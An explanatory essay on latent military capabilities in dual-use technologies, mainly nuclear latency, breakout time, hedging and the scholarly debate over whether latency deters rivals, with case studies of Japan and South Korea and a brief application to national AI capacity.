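# Latent capabilities in dual-use technologies: hedging, rival perceptions and arms control

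## What is a latent capability?

A state has a latent capability when it could quickly produce a weapon, or some other military capacity, from technology, materials and skills it already has, but has not done so. The idea (often shortened to "latency") comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where Japan and Iran are the usual examples. It applies well beyond nuclear weapons, because almost every technology is dual use to some degree, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. A rocket that launches satellites has much in common with a long-range missile, and a laboratory that studies a pathogen for a vaccine could also grow it for a weapon. Governments therefore have to consider what their rivals could build as well as what they have built. They estimate rivals' latent capabilities, develop similar ones, occasionally bomb the facilities behind them, and try with mixed success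 to limit them through agreements.

A civilian uranium enrichment plant is an example of a latent capability. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. The plant turns the uranium into gas and spins it in centrifuges, which separate out the slightly heavier uranium-238, so the share of uranium-235 rises with each pass. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*, while weapons-grade uranium is at least 90 per cent. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, and going from natural uranium to reactor fuel takes more time and effort than going from reactor fuel to bomb material. So a country that has only ever made fuel, honestly and under inspection, is already a good part of the way to making bomb material, even if nobody planned it.

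Analysts disagree about how much a state must have before it counts as latent. Joseph Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a summary of a 2014 workshop in Washington, takes a broad view that includes the technologies, facilities, materials and expertise for a bomb, along with unwritten practical know-how. Christopher Ford (2024), a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, goes further in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, treating latency as a continuum on which almost any reasonably sophisticated country has a place.

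Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent if it has a working plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which means separating plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel. By that test, 32 states have been latent at some time. Ten of them are or were nuclear powers, 17 more had weapons programmes at some point, and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one.

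The plant test misses some cases. The United States had made little progress on either method when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, yet it had a deliverable bomb less than four years later. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who recalls this in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a highly industrialised state without a plant might now build one in under a year if it put everything else aside. Still, it is reasonable to count plants. By Fuhrmann's tally, only seven of the 18 countries that have pursued centrifuge enrichment succeeded, and those seven took ten years on average to get a first demonstration plant running. Other governments also react to the plants. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb sooner than Argentina, but other states worried about Argentina because it had an active programme for making bomb material and Belgium did not.

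### Breakout and hedging

Breakout is the move, open or secret, from a latent capability to an actual one. Breakout time is the time from the decision to the finished capability. In nuclear policy, "breakout time" usually has a narrower meaning, which causes a lot of confusion. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written by a former senior inspector, defines it as the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 27 kilograms.

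A country with 27 kilograms of uranium still has to turn the gas into metal, shape the core and assemble the other components around it before it has a bomb. To threaten anyone at a distance, it also has to fit the bomb to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that put Iran six months from the material and about two years from a weapon. By that assessment, the "breakout" time, which covers only the material, was about a quarter of the time Iran needed to build a weapon.

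Breakout time also measures only a state's capacity, not its intent. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months to three to six months between May 2019 and June 2020, yet the US State Department still judged that Iran was not working on the design of a weapon.

Hedging differs from latency in that it requires intent. A state hedges when it deliberately builds or keeps a latent capability so that it can still choose to make a weapon. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite used hedging to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states forecast in the 1960s never appeared. He argued that many governments had stopped partway or turned back without giving up the option. One participant in Pilat's workshop wanted a narrower definition, limited to states that work on the weapon itself as well as the material for it. That would make hedging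 easier to identify, since weapons work leaves some evidence, but it would exclude a government that builds an enrichment plant with a bomb in mind and goes no further.

The broader meaning is hard to apply because two states can own identical plants, one to hedge and the other just to make fuel, and an outsider can't tell which is which by inspecting the plants. Intentions also change. Whitlark and Mehta cite Taiwan, which has gone back and forth between energy and weapons over its nuclear history.

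### How far built, and how visible

People often confuse how far a rival has developed a capability with how much of it others can see. A capability is hidden when rivals do not know that it exists or do not know its extent. Both latent and finished capabilities can be hidden or visible, which gives four combinations.

| | Visible to rivals | Hidden from rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Latent** | Japan's plutonium | A concealed enrichment plant |
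| **Built** | A declared nuclear arsenal | The Soviet germ-weapons programme |

Japan's stock of separated plutonium is highly visible. The government has published the figures every year since 1994, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, and also sends them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The forum's *Japan’s Plutonium Holdings Remain Unchanged at 44.4 Tonnes* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025. Only about 9.9 tonnes was in Japan. Britain and France held the rest, so the 44.4-tonne total overstates what Japan could access quickly. All nuclear material in Japan is under IAEA safeguards (the agency's system of accounting and inspection), as Japan's Cabinet Office notes in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026).

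A concealed enrichment plant could give its owner the same sort of head start without anyone tracking it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* describes the concern that a secret centrifuge plant in Iran could make weapons-grade uranium without the knowledge of the IAEA or Western intelligence. Iran did build a secret plant near the city of Qom, but Fuhrmann points out that Washington knew about it for three years before revealing it in September 2009. Calling a capability hidden therefore requires saying from whom. During those three years the United States knew about the plant but the public did not, and Iran may well have believed that neither knew.

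The bottom row covers finished weapons. India and Pakistan removed any doubt about their arsenals by testing nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in secret after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Israel does not fit neatly in either column, because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but almost everyone treats it as having them.

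Keeping the questions apart matters because a measure that changes the answer to one may not change the answer to the other. Safeguards keep Japan's plutonium visible but do not reduce the amount. Dismantling half of a country's known centrifuges lengthens its breakout time at the known plant but does not show whether the country has another. The questions are hard to separate for an outsider with poor information, who may not be able to tell which row a rival belongs in. In the early 1990s, the CIA put the odds that North Korea already had one or two bombs at fifty-fifty, according to *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025).

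### Racing without building

Rivals can also race in latent capability alone, without either making a weapon. Suppose states A and B each need twelve months to break out, and each would take two months to notice the other had started. If A goes first, B notices two months later and needs another twelve months, so it spends the last two unarmed against an armed rival. B can remove that exposure by cutting its breakout time to ten months. But then A would be exposed for four months if B went first, so A cuts its own time to eight months, and B responds by cutting to six.

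*T*<sub>A</sub> and *T*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' breakout times, and *d* is the delay before either side notices that the other has started. If A goes first, B is exposed for *d* + *T*<sub>B</sub> − *T*<sub>A</sub>. To avoid any exposure, B needs *T*<sub>B</sub> to be no more than *T*<sub>A</sub> − *d*. Likewise, A needs *T*<sub>A</sub> to be no more than *T*<sub>B</sub> − *d*. Both conditions can hold only if *d* is zero, so if there is any delay, no pair of breakout times lets both sides avoid exposure.

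Real governments are less demanding than the states in this example. If each side can tolerate being exposed for as long as the detection delay (two months in the example), the race need not start. Both have reasons to tolerate it, because one untested bomb has limited military value, as the Arms Control Association argues, and shortening a breakout time costs money and attracts attention. The example does show that a race can start without aggressive intent on either side, because it is enough for each state to fear being second.

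It is hard to say how often this happens. Whitlark and Mehta wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet systematically studied how latency affects arms racing. They mention Saudi Arabia, which began to talk about acquiring the technology after the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with its enrichment plants. That looks like the start of such a race, though talk is weak evidence of what a state will do. Two neighbours may also be building up latency at the same time for reasons that have little to do with each other. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026) describes both countries as pursuing latency and attributes this to fading confidence in American protection.

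An analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that states have rarely built nuclear weapons just because a rival did, and that restraint and hedging have been far more common. This is a good argument against predictions of a cascade of new nuclear powers, but it doesn't count against a race in latent capability, because such a race consists of states hedging in response to their rivals.

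Matching can also be planned. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, accepted that no guard force could stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own soil. In a passage that Ford quotes, it proposed making sure that other nations had similar plants on their soil, so that a seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage".

### Arms control and AI: some terms

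Governments can negotiate over the delay *d*. Arms control means agreeing to limit weapons or the activities that lead to them, and verification means checking that the other parties comply. States can do some verification without cooperation, using their own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, to count things like missile silos from a distance. Satellites cannot measure the percentage of uranium-235 inside a centrifuge hall, however, so the state being checked has to let inspectors in.

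The main nuclear treaty, the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, bans its non-nuclear members from making nuclear weapons but allows them to have a latent capability. One of Pilat's participants thought fewer countries would have joined otherwise. The 2015 deal with Iran was unusual in limiting the latent capability itself. It capped the level of enrichment and the number of centrifuges, which extended Iran's breakout time to about a year. This was meant to lengthen the response window, the time other states have to act after they detect a breakout and before it becomes decisive.

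A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, the developer repeatedly runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so a government can build on a model that someone else has trained. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme did this with Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from China's Alibaba.

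Guy Ward-Jackson and Keegan McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, apply the idea of nuclear latency directly to AI. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models and should instead aim for "AI latency", meaning enough compute, data and skilled people to produce a "good enough" model quickly if a crisis cut off its access to foreign ones. They cite Japan as their clearest precedent. The comparison is loose, because Europe would mainly be holding in reserve a replacement for a service it already uses, whereas Japan's plutonium is a step towards a weapon it has never had. But the same engineers and data centres could also serve an army, and a rival would find their purpose as hard to judge from outside as that of an enrichment plant.

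## What do states gain by stopping short of a weapon?

A government that stops short of a bomb avoids a lot of expense. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces from 1940 to 1996, according to a Brookings Institution estimate that Fuhrmann cites in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. A new nuclear state would also risk sanctions and strained alliances. Building a bomb is also hard to undo. South Africa is the only country that has built its own bombs and later dismantled them all. But these drawbacks don't explain why a state would pay for an enrichment plant just to keep the option open. Hedgers must think the option has value even while unused.

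Levite defined hedging as keeping, or appearing to keep, the option to acquire nuclear weapons within weeks to a few years using the state's own technical capacity. Including states that only appear to have this option makes sense if the benefits depend on what other governments believe, but it means a hedger can bluff about its capacity as well as its intentions.

### Three kinds of hedger

The political scientist Vipin Narang divides hedgers into three types: technical, insurance and hard. *How Nations Go Nuclear*, Shellenberger's interview with Narang, lists these alongside Narang's three ways of actively pursuing a bomb: building it as fast as possible, building it in secret, or building it before a powerful patron withdraws its protection.

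Narang predicts a state's strategy from whether it faces a serious threat, whether a great power has formally promised to defend it, and whether its politicians agree that they want a bomb. A technical hedger faces no pressing threat. It has the plants and the engineers, usually for civilian reasons, but little or no visible weapons research, and its officials say little about a bomb. It is the hardest of the three types of hedger to tell from a country that only wants nuclear fuel.

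An insurance hedger has a protector and worries about losing it, so its behaviour should respond to the protector's. Its ministers bring up the nuclear option when the ally withdraws troops or questions the alliance, and drop it after a reassuring visit. They may also say openly what their restraint depends on.

A hard hedger faces a threat without a formal security guarantee, but domestic disagreement keeps it from building a weapon. The Arms Control Association's review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* describes its position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". The visible signs are a domestic debate about whether to build and, often, preparatory work that goes beyond civilian needs. India in the mid-1960s fits this description. It had fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri then reluctantly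 accepted a project on nuclear explosives.

These types describe a state's politics much more than its equipment. An insurance hedger that loses its ally can become a hard hedger, or start building a weapon, without adding any centrifuges.

### What an unbuilt bomb can do

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it started making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had reactors and had built a small reprocessing plant outside Belgrade.

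Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation, because the threatened punishment is that the state will acquire a bomb. That is milder than a nuclear strike, but rivals still want to avoid it because they would lose the option of invading and have to live with the risk of accidents and unauthorised launches. The threat is also fairly believable, since a state has far less to lose by building a bomb than by using one. But it works only if the rival expects the state not to build one when left alone, since otherwise the rival has no reason to hold back.

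A state can also hint that it would build a bomb during a war and then use it, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by delayed attack. Or it can leave rivals unsure whether it already has one, which he calls deterrence by doubt. Both threaten a nuclear strike, which is severe enough that they could deter even if rivals thought it unlikely. With delayed attack, however, the attacker may win before the bomb is ready. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union took Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and no non-nuclear state today could build a bomb that fast if it started work only when the war began.

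Fuhrmann uses Iraq to illustrate deterrence by doubt, but the case is better evidence of that strategy's limits. Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990, hoping for a first weapon by April 1991. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, worried that Iraq might already have a device. The coalition still started bombing in January and had freed Kuwait by the end of February.

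Delay also weakens the milder threat, because a leader who provokes a neighbour into arming may have left office by the time the bomb exists, and can blame someone else for it in the meantime.

A threat to build a bomb may work better on allies than on enemies. In 1973 Spain, which was not yet in NATO, showed Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a study indicating that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann reads the message as a request for more protection, with the bomb as the alternative. An ally can respond to such a message by promising more protection or sending troops, without giving in to an enemy. This leverage lasts only as long as the ally objects to the bomb. Donald Trump has in the past endorsed the idea of Japan getting its own nuclear weapons, and if that became American policy, a Japanese threat to build them would not win it more American protection.

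The ability to build a bomb quickly insures a state against abandonment by its protector, even if the state never mentions the bomb to anyone. Suppose a state would need eight years to build a bomb from scratch but one year with an enrichment plant already running. If its protector leaves without warning, the plant cuts the period in which it has neither an ally nor a weapon from eight years to one. A government that cares only about insurance should want the shortest breakout time it can get without alarming others, while a government that wants to bargain may prefer a longer one.

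### Can a state be too close to a bomb?

Tristan Volpe, a political scientist, argues in his 2023 book *Leveraging Latency* that states can gain bargaining leverage from the ability to build a bomb. In a summary for the NPS Foundation, he describes this leverage as an upside-down U, low when a state is far from a bomb or very close to one, with a "sweet spot" in between. A state that demands something in return for not building has to convince others that it will build if refused and that it will stop if satisfied. More capability helps with the threat but makes the promise harder to believe.

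Let *r* be the chance that the state builds a bomb if its rival refuses the demand, and *s* the chance that it builds one even if the rival agrees. A concession lowers the risk of a bomb by *r* − *s*, and the rival should concede no more than that reduction is worth to it. The figures below are invented to illustrate the argument.

| The state's capability | Chance it builds if refused (*r*) | Chance it builds anyway (*s*) | What a concession buys (*r* − *s*) |
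| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Middle | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| High | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The hump appears whenever *r* rises earlier than *s* as the state's capability grows. Volpe thinks *r* does rise earlier, and he links the limits of the sweet spot to the ability to make bomb material. He tests the idea on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, according to New Books Network's summary of his book, *Leveraging Latency*.

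Fuhrmann thinks that being closer to a bomb is generally better, provided the state can reassure others. It can do so, he says, by joining and complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. Volpe answers that once a state has made fissile material, it would have to give up too much to make such signals credible.

Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree mainly about the bottom row of the table. Volpe is right that leverage falls if *s* has to be high for any state with the material in hand, but leverage keeps growing if a long record of restraint can keep *s* near zero. Japan supports Fuhrmann's view, since it passed this point long ago and hardly anyone expects it to build a bomb. But few countries have a comparable record, and a state that acquired its first large plant during a crisis would probably fit Volpe's bottom row better.

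Volpe and Fuhrmann are also studying partly different things. Volpe studies how states extract concessions, where the rival has to do something costly and wants a firm promise in return. Fuhrmann mostly studies deterrence, which only requires the rival to leave things as they are. A state could easily be too close to a bomb to win concessions but still close enough to make an invader hesitate.

### Counting disputes

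The statistical work starts from lists of enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of every such plant they could identify from 1939 to 2012, a total of 241 in 31 countries. They searched the records of the 69 countries that had run a research reactor and included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. Twenty-one of the 31 countries had built at least one plant in secret, so the list may well be missing a few recent ones.

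Fuhrmann and Tkach then tested whether latent states are targeted in fewer conflicts. For each year from 1945 to 2000, they paired a possible attacker with a possible target (for example, Argentina and Chile in 1978) and checked whether the first state had started a militarised dispute with the second. Such a dispute can be a threat, a show of force or fighting. They counted any unarmed state with at least one operating plant as latent and used the control variables of an earlier study of nuclear weapons and conflict. With the other variables at their averages, a latent target was nearly 40 per cent less likely to face a dispute than a non-latent one.

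The result held when they also controlled for active weapons programmes. They also found that latent states were 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but that link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the attacker's own weapons programme. They called the findings far from definitive.

Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It used a different research design and looked only at violent disputes, leaving out threats and shows of force. It found no significant relationship between latency and being targeted, but latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. The paper concludes that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

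Fuhrmann's theory predicts that latency prevents serious disputes but not small ones, because a threat to build a bomb is believable only when the stakes are high. Nobody would expect Japan to build one, to use his example, because Russian military planes briefly entered its airspace in January 2006. Yet the standard list of militarised disputes includes that incident, and the 2015 test took its outcome from a similar list. If Fuhrmann is right, the effect of latency should be clearest in violent disputes, where Mehta and Whitlark found none. Reconciling the two results by saying that latency prevents only small disputes would therefore conflict with his theory.

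Fuhrmann later argues that the effect of latency depends on what the latent state seems to want. He calls a programme unrestrained when the leadership has decided to build a bomb, gives the work high priority with broad support at home, and has no intention of turning back. Any other programme counts as restrained, even if officials consider building a bomb. If the two kinds have opposite effects, a study that combines them could easily find no overall effect.

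In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) examined pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010, using an expanded list of about 250 nuclear sites in 33 countries. He measured how similarly two rivals voted at the United Nations before and after one of them became latent, and compared the change with that in similar pairs. When the new latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 per cent closer, and this lasted at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved 10 to 32 per cent further apart.

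He also reports that restrained latent states had fewer international crises, that their rivals were less likely to seek bombs, and that American allies among them eventually received more US troops. States with unrestrained programmes got much less reliable protection and faced a greater risk of attack and arms races. The UN result has the clearest numbers, but it is only indirect evidence about security, because a rival can change its votes without becoming less likely to attack.

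### Who becomes latent?

Many states acquire enrichment plants because they already feel threatened, so latency can look useless or harmful even when it is helping. Suppose that, without latency, a threatened state faces a dispute in 10 per cent of years and a safe one in 2 per cent, and that latency halves both rates. If four in five latent states are threatened but only one in five of the others, latent states will face disputes in 4.2 per cent of years and the others in 3.6 per cent. A simple comparison of the two groups would wrongly suggest that latency raises the risk of disputes.

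This might explain why Mehta and Whitlark found no deterrence. But selection can also bias the results the other way. Rich, stable countries with strong allies, such as the Netherlands, are also good at building centrifuges, and they were unlikely to be attacked anyway. Control variables reduce both biases to the extent that researchers can measure how threatened a state is, but they can't account for a threat that only its government knew about.

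Comparing the same rivals before and after, as Fuhrmann did in 2024, is an improvement because it controls for differences between pairs that stay constant over time. However, it does not control for other changes that happen at the same time. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it had enriched uranium. A month later an elected government replaced the military one, and relations with Brazil improved over the following years. A researcher making a before-and-after comparison could easily mistake the new government's effect on relations for the effect of the enrichment plant.

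The distinction between restrained and unrestrained programmes has a similar weakness. A state has less reason to race for a bomb when relations with its rival are improving than when they are getting worse. Fuhrmann wants to measure how nuclear programmes affect relations, but some of the gap between the two groups may arise because relations affect the programmes. Matching on earlier behaviour helps only if the change in relations had already begun to show in that behaviour.

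There are also few cases. Lodgaard, in a note on Fuhrmann's book, counts 13 countries that got only as far as laboratory quantities of bomb material, ten that could make enough for at least one bomb but stopped there, and ten that built weapons. A dataset of state pairs contains thousands of observations, but it counts the Netherlands' decision to enrich uranium once for every possible attacker in every year. There are only about 33 underlying decisions, so one or two unusual countries can greatly affect the results.

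Fuhrmann is fairly open about the limits of his data. He codes what a latent state was doing, but his theory depends on what its rivals thought it was doing, and he says that officials within a single government often disagree about that. He now regards the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies, which show that leaders believe in the strategy. For instance, a secret Brazilian document from 1978 described latency as increasing the country's "political, economic bargaining power". Such statements are good evidence of why states hedge but weaker evidence that hedging works, since officials who want money for a nuclear programme have a strong incentive to say that it does.

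Together, the studies make a decent case that a restrained programme does not usually damage a state's relations with its rivals, and that it can help an ally get more attention from the United States. The case that latency prevents wars is much weaker. Fuhrmann himself expects the benefits to be small and inconsistent.

### Japan

Japan has more latent capability than any other state without nuclear weapons, at least as measured by separated plutonium. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for one bomb, so the 9.9 tonnes held in the country would be enough for more than 1,200. The size of the stockpile is a poor guide to how soon Japan could have even one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites a 1999 US Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that it could have one within a year, while other analysts' guesses range from under six months to two years.

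Japan's official position is that it is not hedging. Prime Minister Eisaku Satō declared in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country, and its governments have always described its plutonium as reactor fuel. That description has some merit. Much of the stock built up because Japan paid Britain and France to reprocess its used fuel and then had too few reactors able to burn the plutonium, so the size of the stock is a poor guide to Japan's intentions. But a Foreign Ministry planning paper from 1969, secret at the time, recommended staying non-nuclear for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make weapons. That policy is hedging by almost any definition, although the paper was not a cabinet decision.

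Some officials have openly described the benefits. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, said that Japan's nuclear latency has "very great defensive deterrent functions". An unnamed defence official said that Japan would start the process of building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even without a nuclear warhead. American officials have also used the possibility as leverage. As vice president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea.

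It isn't clear that Biden's warning achieved much. China voted for tougher UN sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017, which is roughly what he wanted, but it had its own reasons to be angry about the tests, and North Korea kept testing. Nor can anyone tell whether latency has prevented attacks on Japan, because Japan has had an American defence treaty and American troops throughout. A rival considering an attack would have to worry about the existing American arsenal long before Japan could build its own.

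Japan's nuclear capacity more plausibly helps it by giving the United States a reason to keep its promises to Japan credible, which fits Narang's description of an insurance hedger. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still puts Japan with Germany and the Netherlands among the states best placed to benefit, because each can make bomb material and few people think any of them is building a bomb.

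### South Korea

South Korea tried to get leverage from much less capability. In the 1970s it sought a reprocessing plant from France, ostensibly for civilian use, while it had a weapons programme. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted Washington to make clear that the "whole range of security and political relationships" was at stake, and South Korea dropped the plant in 1976. The United States, South Korea's own protector, had imposed the burden that Mehta and Whitlark describe before the plant was built.

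South Korea's enrichment and reprocessing work has never gone beyond laboratory scale. According to Fuhrmann, the country lacks the technology to make enough material for even one bomb, which puts it in a weaker position than Japan. Yet in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew worse. That April, the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to visit, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The timing suggests that an ally can gain concessions for restraint without a large enrichment or reprocessing plant, perhaps because Washington was thinking about what South Korean industry could do in a few years. However, North Korea's missile tests also gave the United States a reason to act, and it might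 have offered much the same without Yoon's remark.

The argument in 2026 is about whether South Korea should have enrichment and reprocessing plants. Its agreement with the United States requires American consent for both activities. In a joint statement in November 2025, Washington supported a process leading to both for peaceful purposes. That was a large change from Sneider's position, but the statement left open what South Korea would build and under what conditions.

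Supporters have a respectable civilian argument. South Korea runs more than two dozen reactors, buys its enriched uranium abroad and is running short of space for used fuel. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that an American ban on Russian enriched uranium takes effect in 2028, so countries are considering plants of their own to guard against shortages. Critics reply that such plants would cut South Korea's breakout time whatever the reason for building them, which some South Korean advocates of latency see as an advantage.

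South Korean researchers have long favoured pyroprocessing, a method of reprocessing that leaves the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements. The mixture is less convenient for a bomb, but a state that can run the process has already done much of the work of separating plutonium.

Fuhrmann's theory implies that a larger plant would give South Korea more leverage as long as the country kept its reputation for restraint. Volpe's implies that South Korea's leverage may peak earlier, while the United States can still offer something in exchange for a smaller plant or none. In either case, the leverage would depend on how North Korea, China and Japan reacted. South Korea's record is less reassuring than Japan's because South Korea once had a weapons programme.

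Outsiders could infer something about South Korea's aims from its choice of enrichment plant. A share in a plant on American soil could fuel its reactors without bringing it much closer to a bomb. Accepting that arrangement would be fairly good evidence that Seoul mainly wanted fuel. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since a country can want a plant at home for the jobs, or because it doesn't trust foreign suppliers, without wanting a weapon.

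## How do rivals judge a capacity they cannot fully see?

Foreign analysts almost never witness a government deciding to build a weapon, so they have to work out what a rival could build, and whether it intends to, from indirect signs such as a plant that uses more electricity than its stated purpose requires, an order for unusually strong metal tubes, or a physicist who suddenly stops publishing. These signs are usually better evidence of capacity than of intent. The size of a centrifuge hall, for example, indicates how fast a state could make bomb material, but not whether it plans to.

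A government can learn little about a rival's intent from an ambiguous sign. Suppose, for illustration, that it puts the chance that the rival has a weapons programme at 10 per cent, and then discovers a new enrichment plant. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the old odds by the chance of finding such a plant if there is a programme, divided by the chance of finding one if there isn't. If a rival without a programme was just as likely to build the plant, to make fuel, this ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. The government may still be right to worry more, because the plant has shortened the rival's breakout time.

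A report of engineers shaping bomb cores is much more informative. Suppose the government would get such a report 30 per cent of the time if there were a programme, and 1 per cent of the time, through error or invention, if there weren't. The report is then 30 times as likely if there is a programme, so receiving it should raise the estimate to 77 per cent. The absence of a report is strong evidence against a programme only if the government would rarely miss a real one. Here it would miss one 70 per cent of the time, so the estimate should fall only to about 7 per cent. If it would miss one only 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to 0.6 per cent.

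### The security dilemma

A state that makes itself safer often makes its neighbours less safe, even if it wants nothing from them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this problem. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any country with a coast or overseas trade had to consider what that navy could do to it.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much milder when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other and get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. For latent capabilities, the equivalent is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology, and it is often poor. A state that wants insurance against losing its ally and a state preparing to build a bomb may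 buy the same centrifuges and train the same engineers. A cautious neighbour has to allow for the worse possibility, so it may start hedging too, which the first state may take as proof that it was right to hedge. Jervis thought states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others, which makes this misreading more likely.

A British army memo from 1903 discussed railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Railways are dual use because they can carry goods or troops. The memo covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money to be no better off, but that was still much better than letting Russia build alone, so the memo favoured building.

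The details of a capacity sometimes help rivals judge its purpose. Jervis points out that transport links with no commercial value alarm rivals more, because only a military purpose can explain them. Uranium enriched well beyond what any of a country's reactors can use is alarming for the same reason. But governments can easily disagree about how much a state needs. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength and insisted on 60. The Japanese spokesman said his public would conclude that America wanted to keep the option of attacking.

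The most convincing way for a peaceful hedger to prove its intentions is to give up the plant, but that would leave it without insurance. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can safely reveal their motives only under narrow conditions, when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Most hedgers do not meet the first condition.

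Uncertainty about a rival's capacity matters more when trusting that rival wrongly would do more harm. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because it was an island, but Austria could not because it was surrounded by strong powers. A long response window also lets a state wait. A government that would have two years to react to a breakout can assume for now that an ambiguous plant is peaceful, but one that would have two weeks probably can't.

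### Showing and hiding

The owner of a capability has some control over what its rivals see. Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some capabilities work only while they are secret. If a state can disable a rival's missiles through a software flaw, the rival can fix the flaw once it finds out. But a capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The owner could announce the capability without giving details, but the rival may not believe the announcement, and a demonstration might reveal how to counter the capability.

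Scholars had generally concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, disagree where two states expect to compete in peacetime for many years, since impressing the rival may then be worth some loss of effectiveness in war. They say that the decision depends mainly on two conditions:

- **Uniqueness.** A state can more easily afford to reveal a capability if it has, or could develop, another way to do the same job.
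- **The rival's likely response.** Revealing costs less if the rival would find a countermeasure expensive, or if its military would be slow to adopt one.

The main case is American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The US Navy was very good at this in the 1960s, and American leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by building quieter submarines. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets responded, and the United States took years to recover some of the lost ability.

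The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. It released intercepted radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The interception method was useful but not unique, and changing procedures would have been expensive and disruptive for the Soviet air defence forces.

Both decisions fit the theory, but a theory is easy to fit after the fact. A historian who knows that a government hid a capability may be more likely to call it unique. The record also leaves out capabilities that are still secret. Holmes (2020) adds in *Article Review 145* that a state need not choose between showing and hiding a weapon, because it can show what the weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long's account of stealth aircraft supports him. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding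 them false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it.

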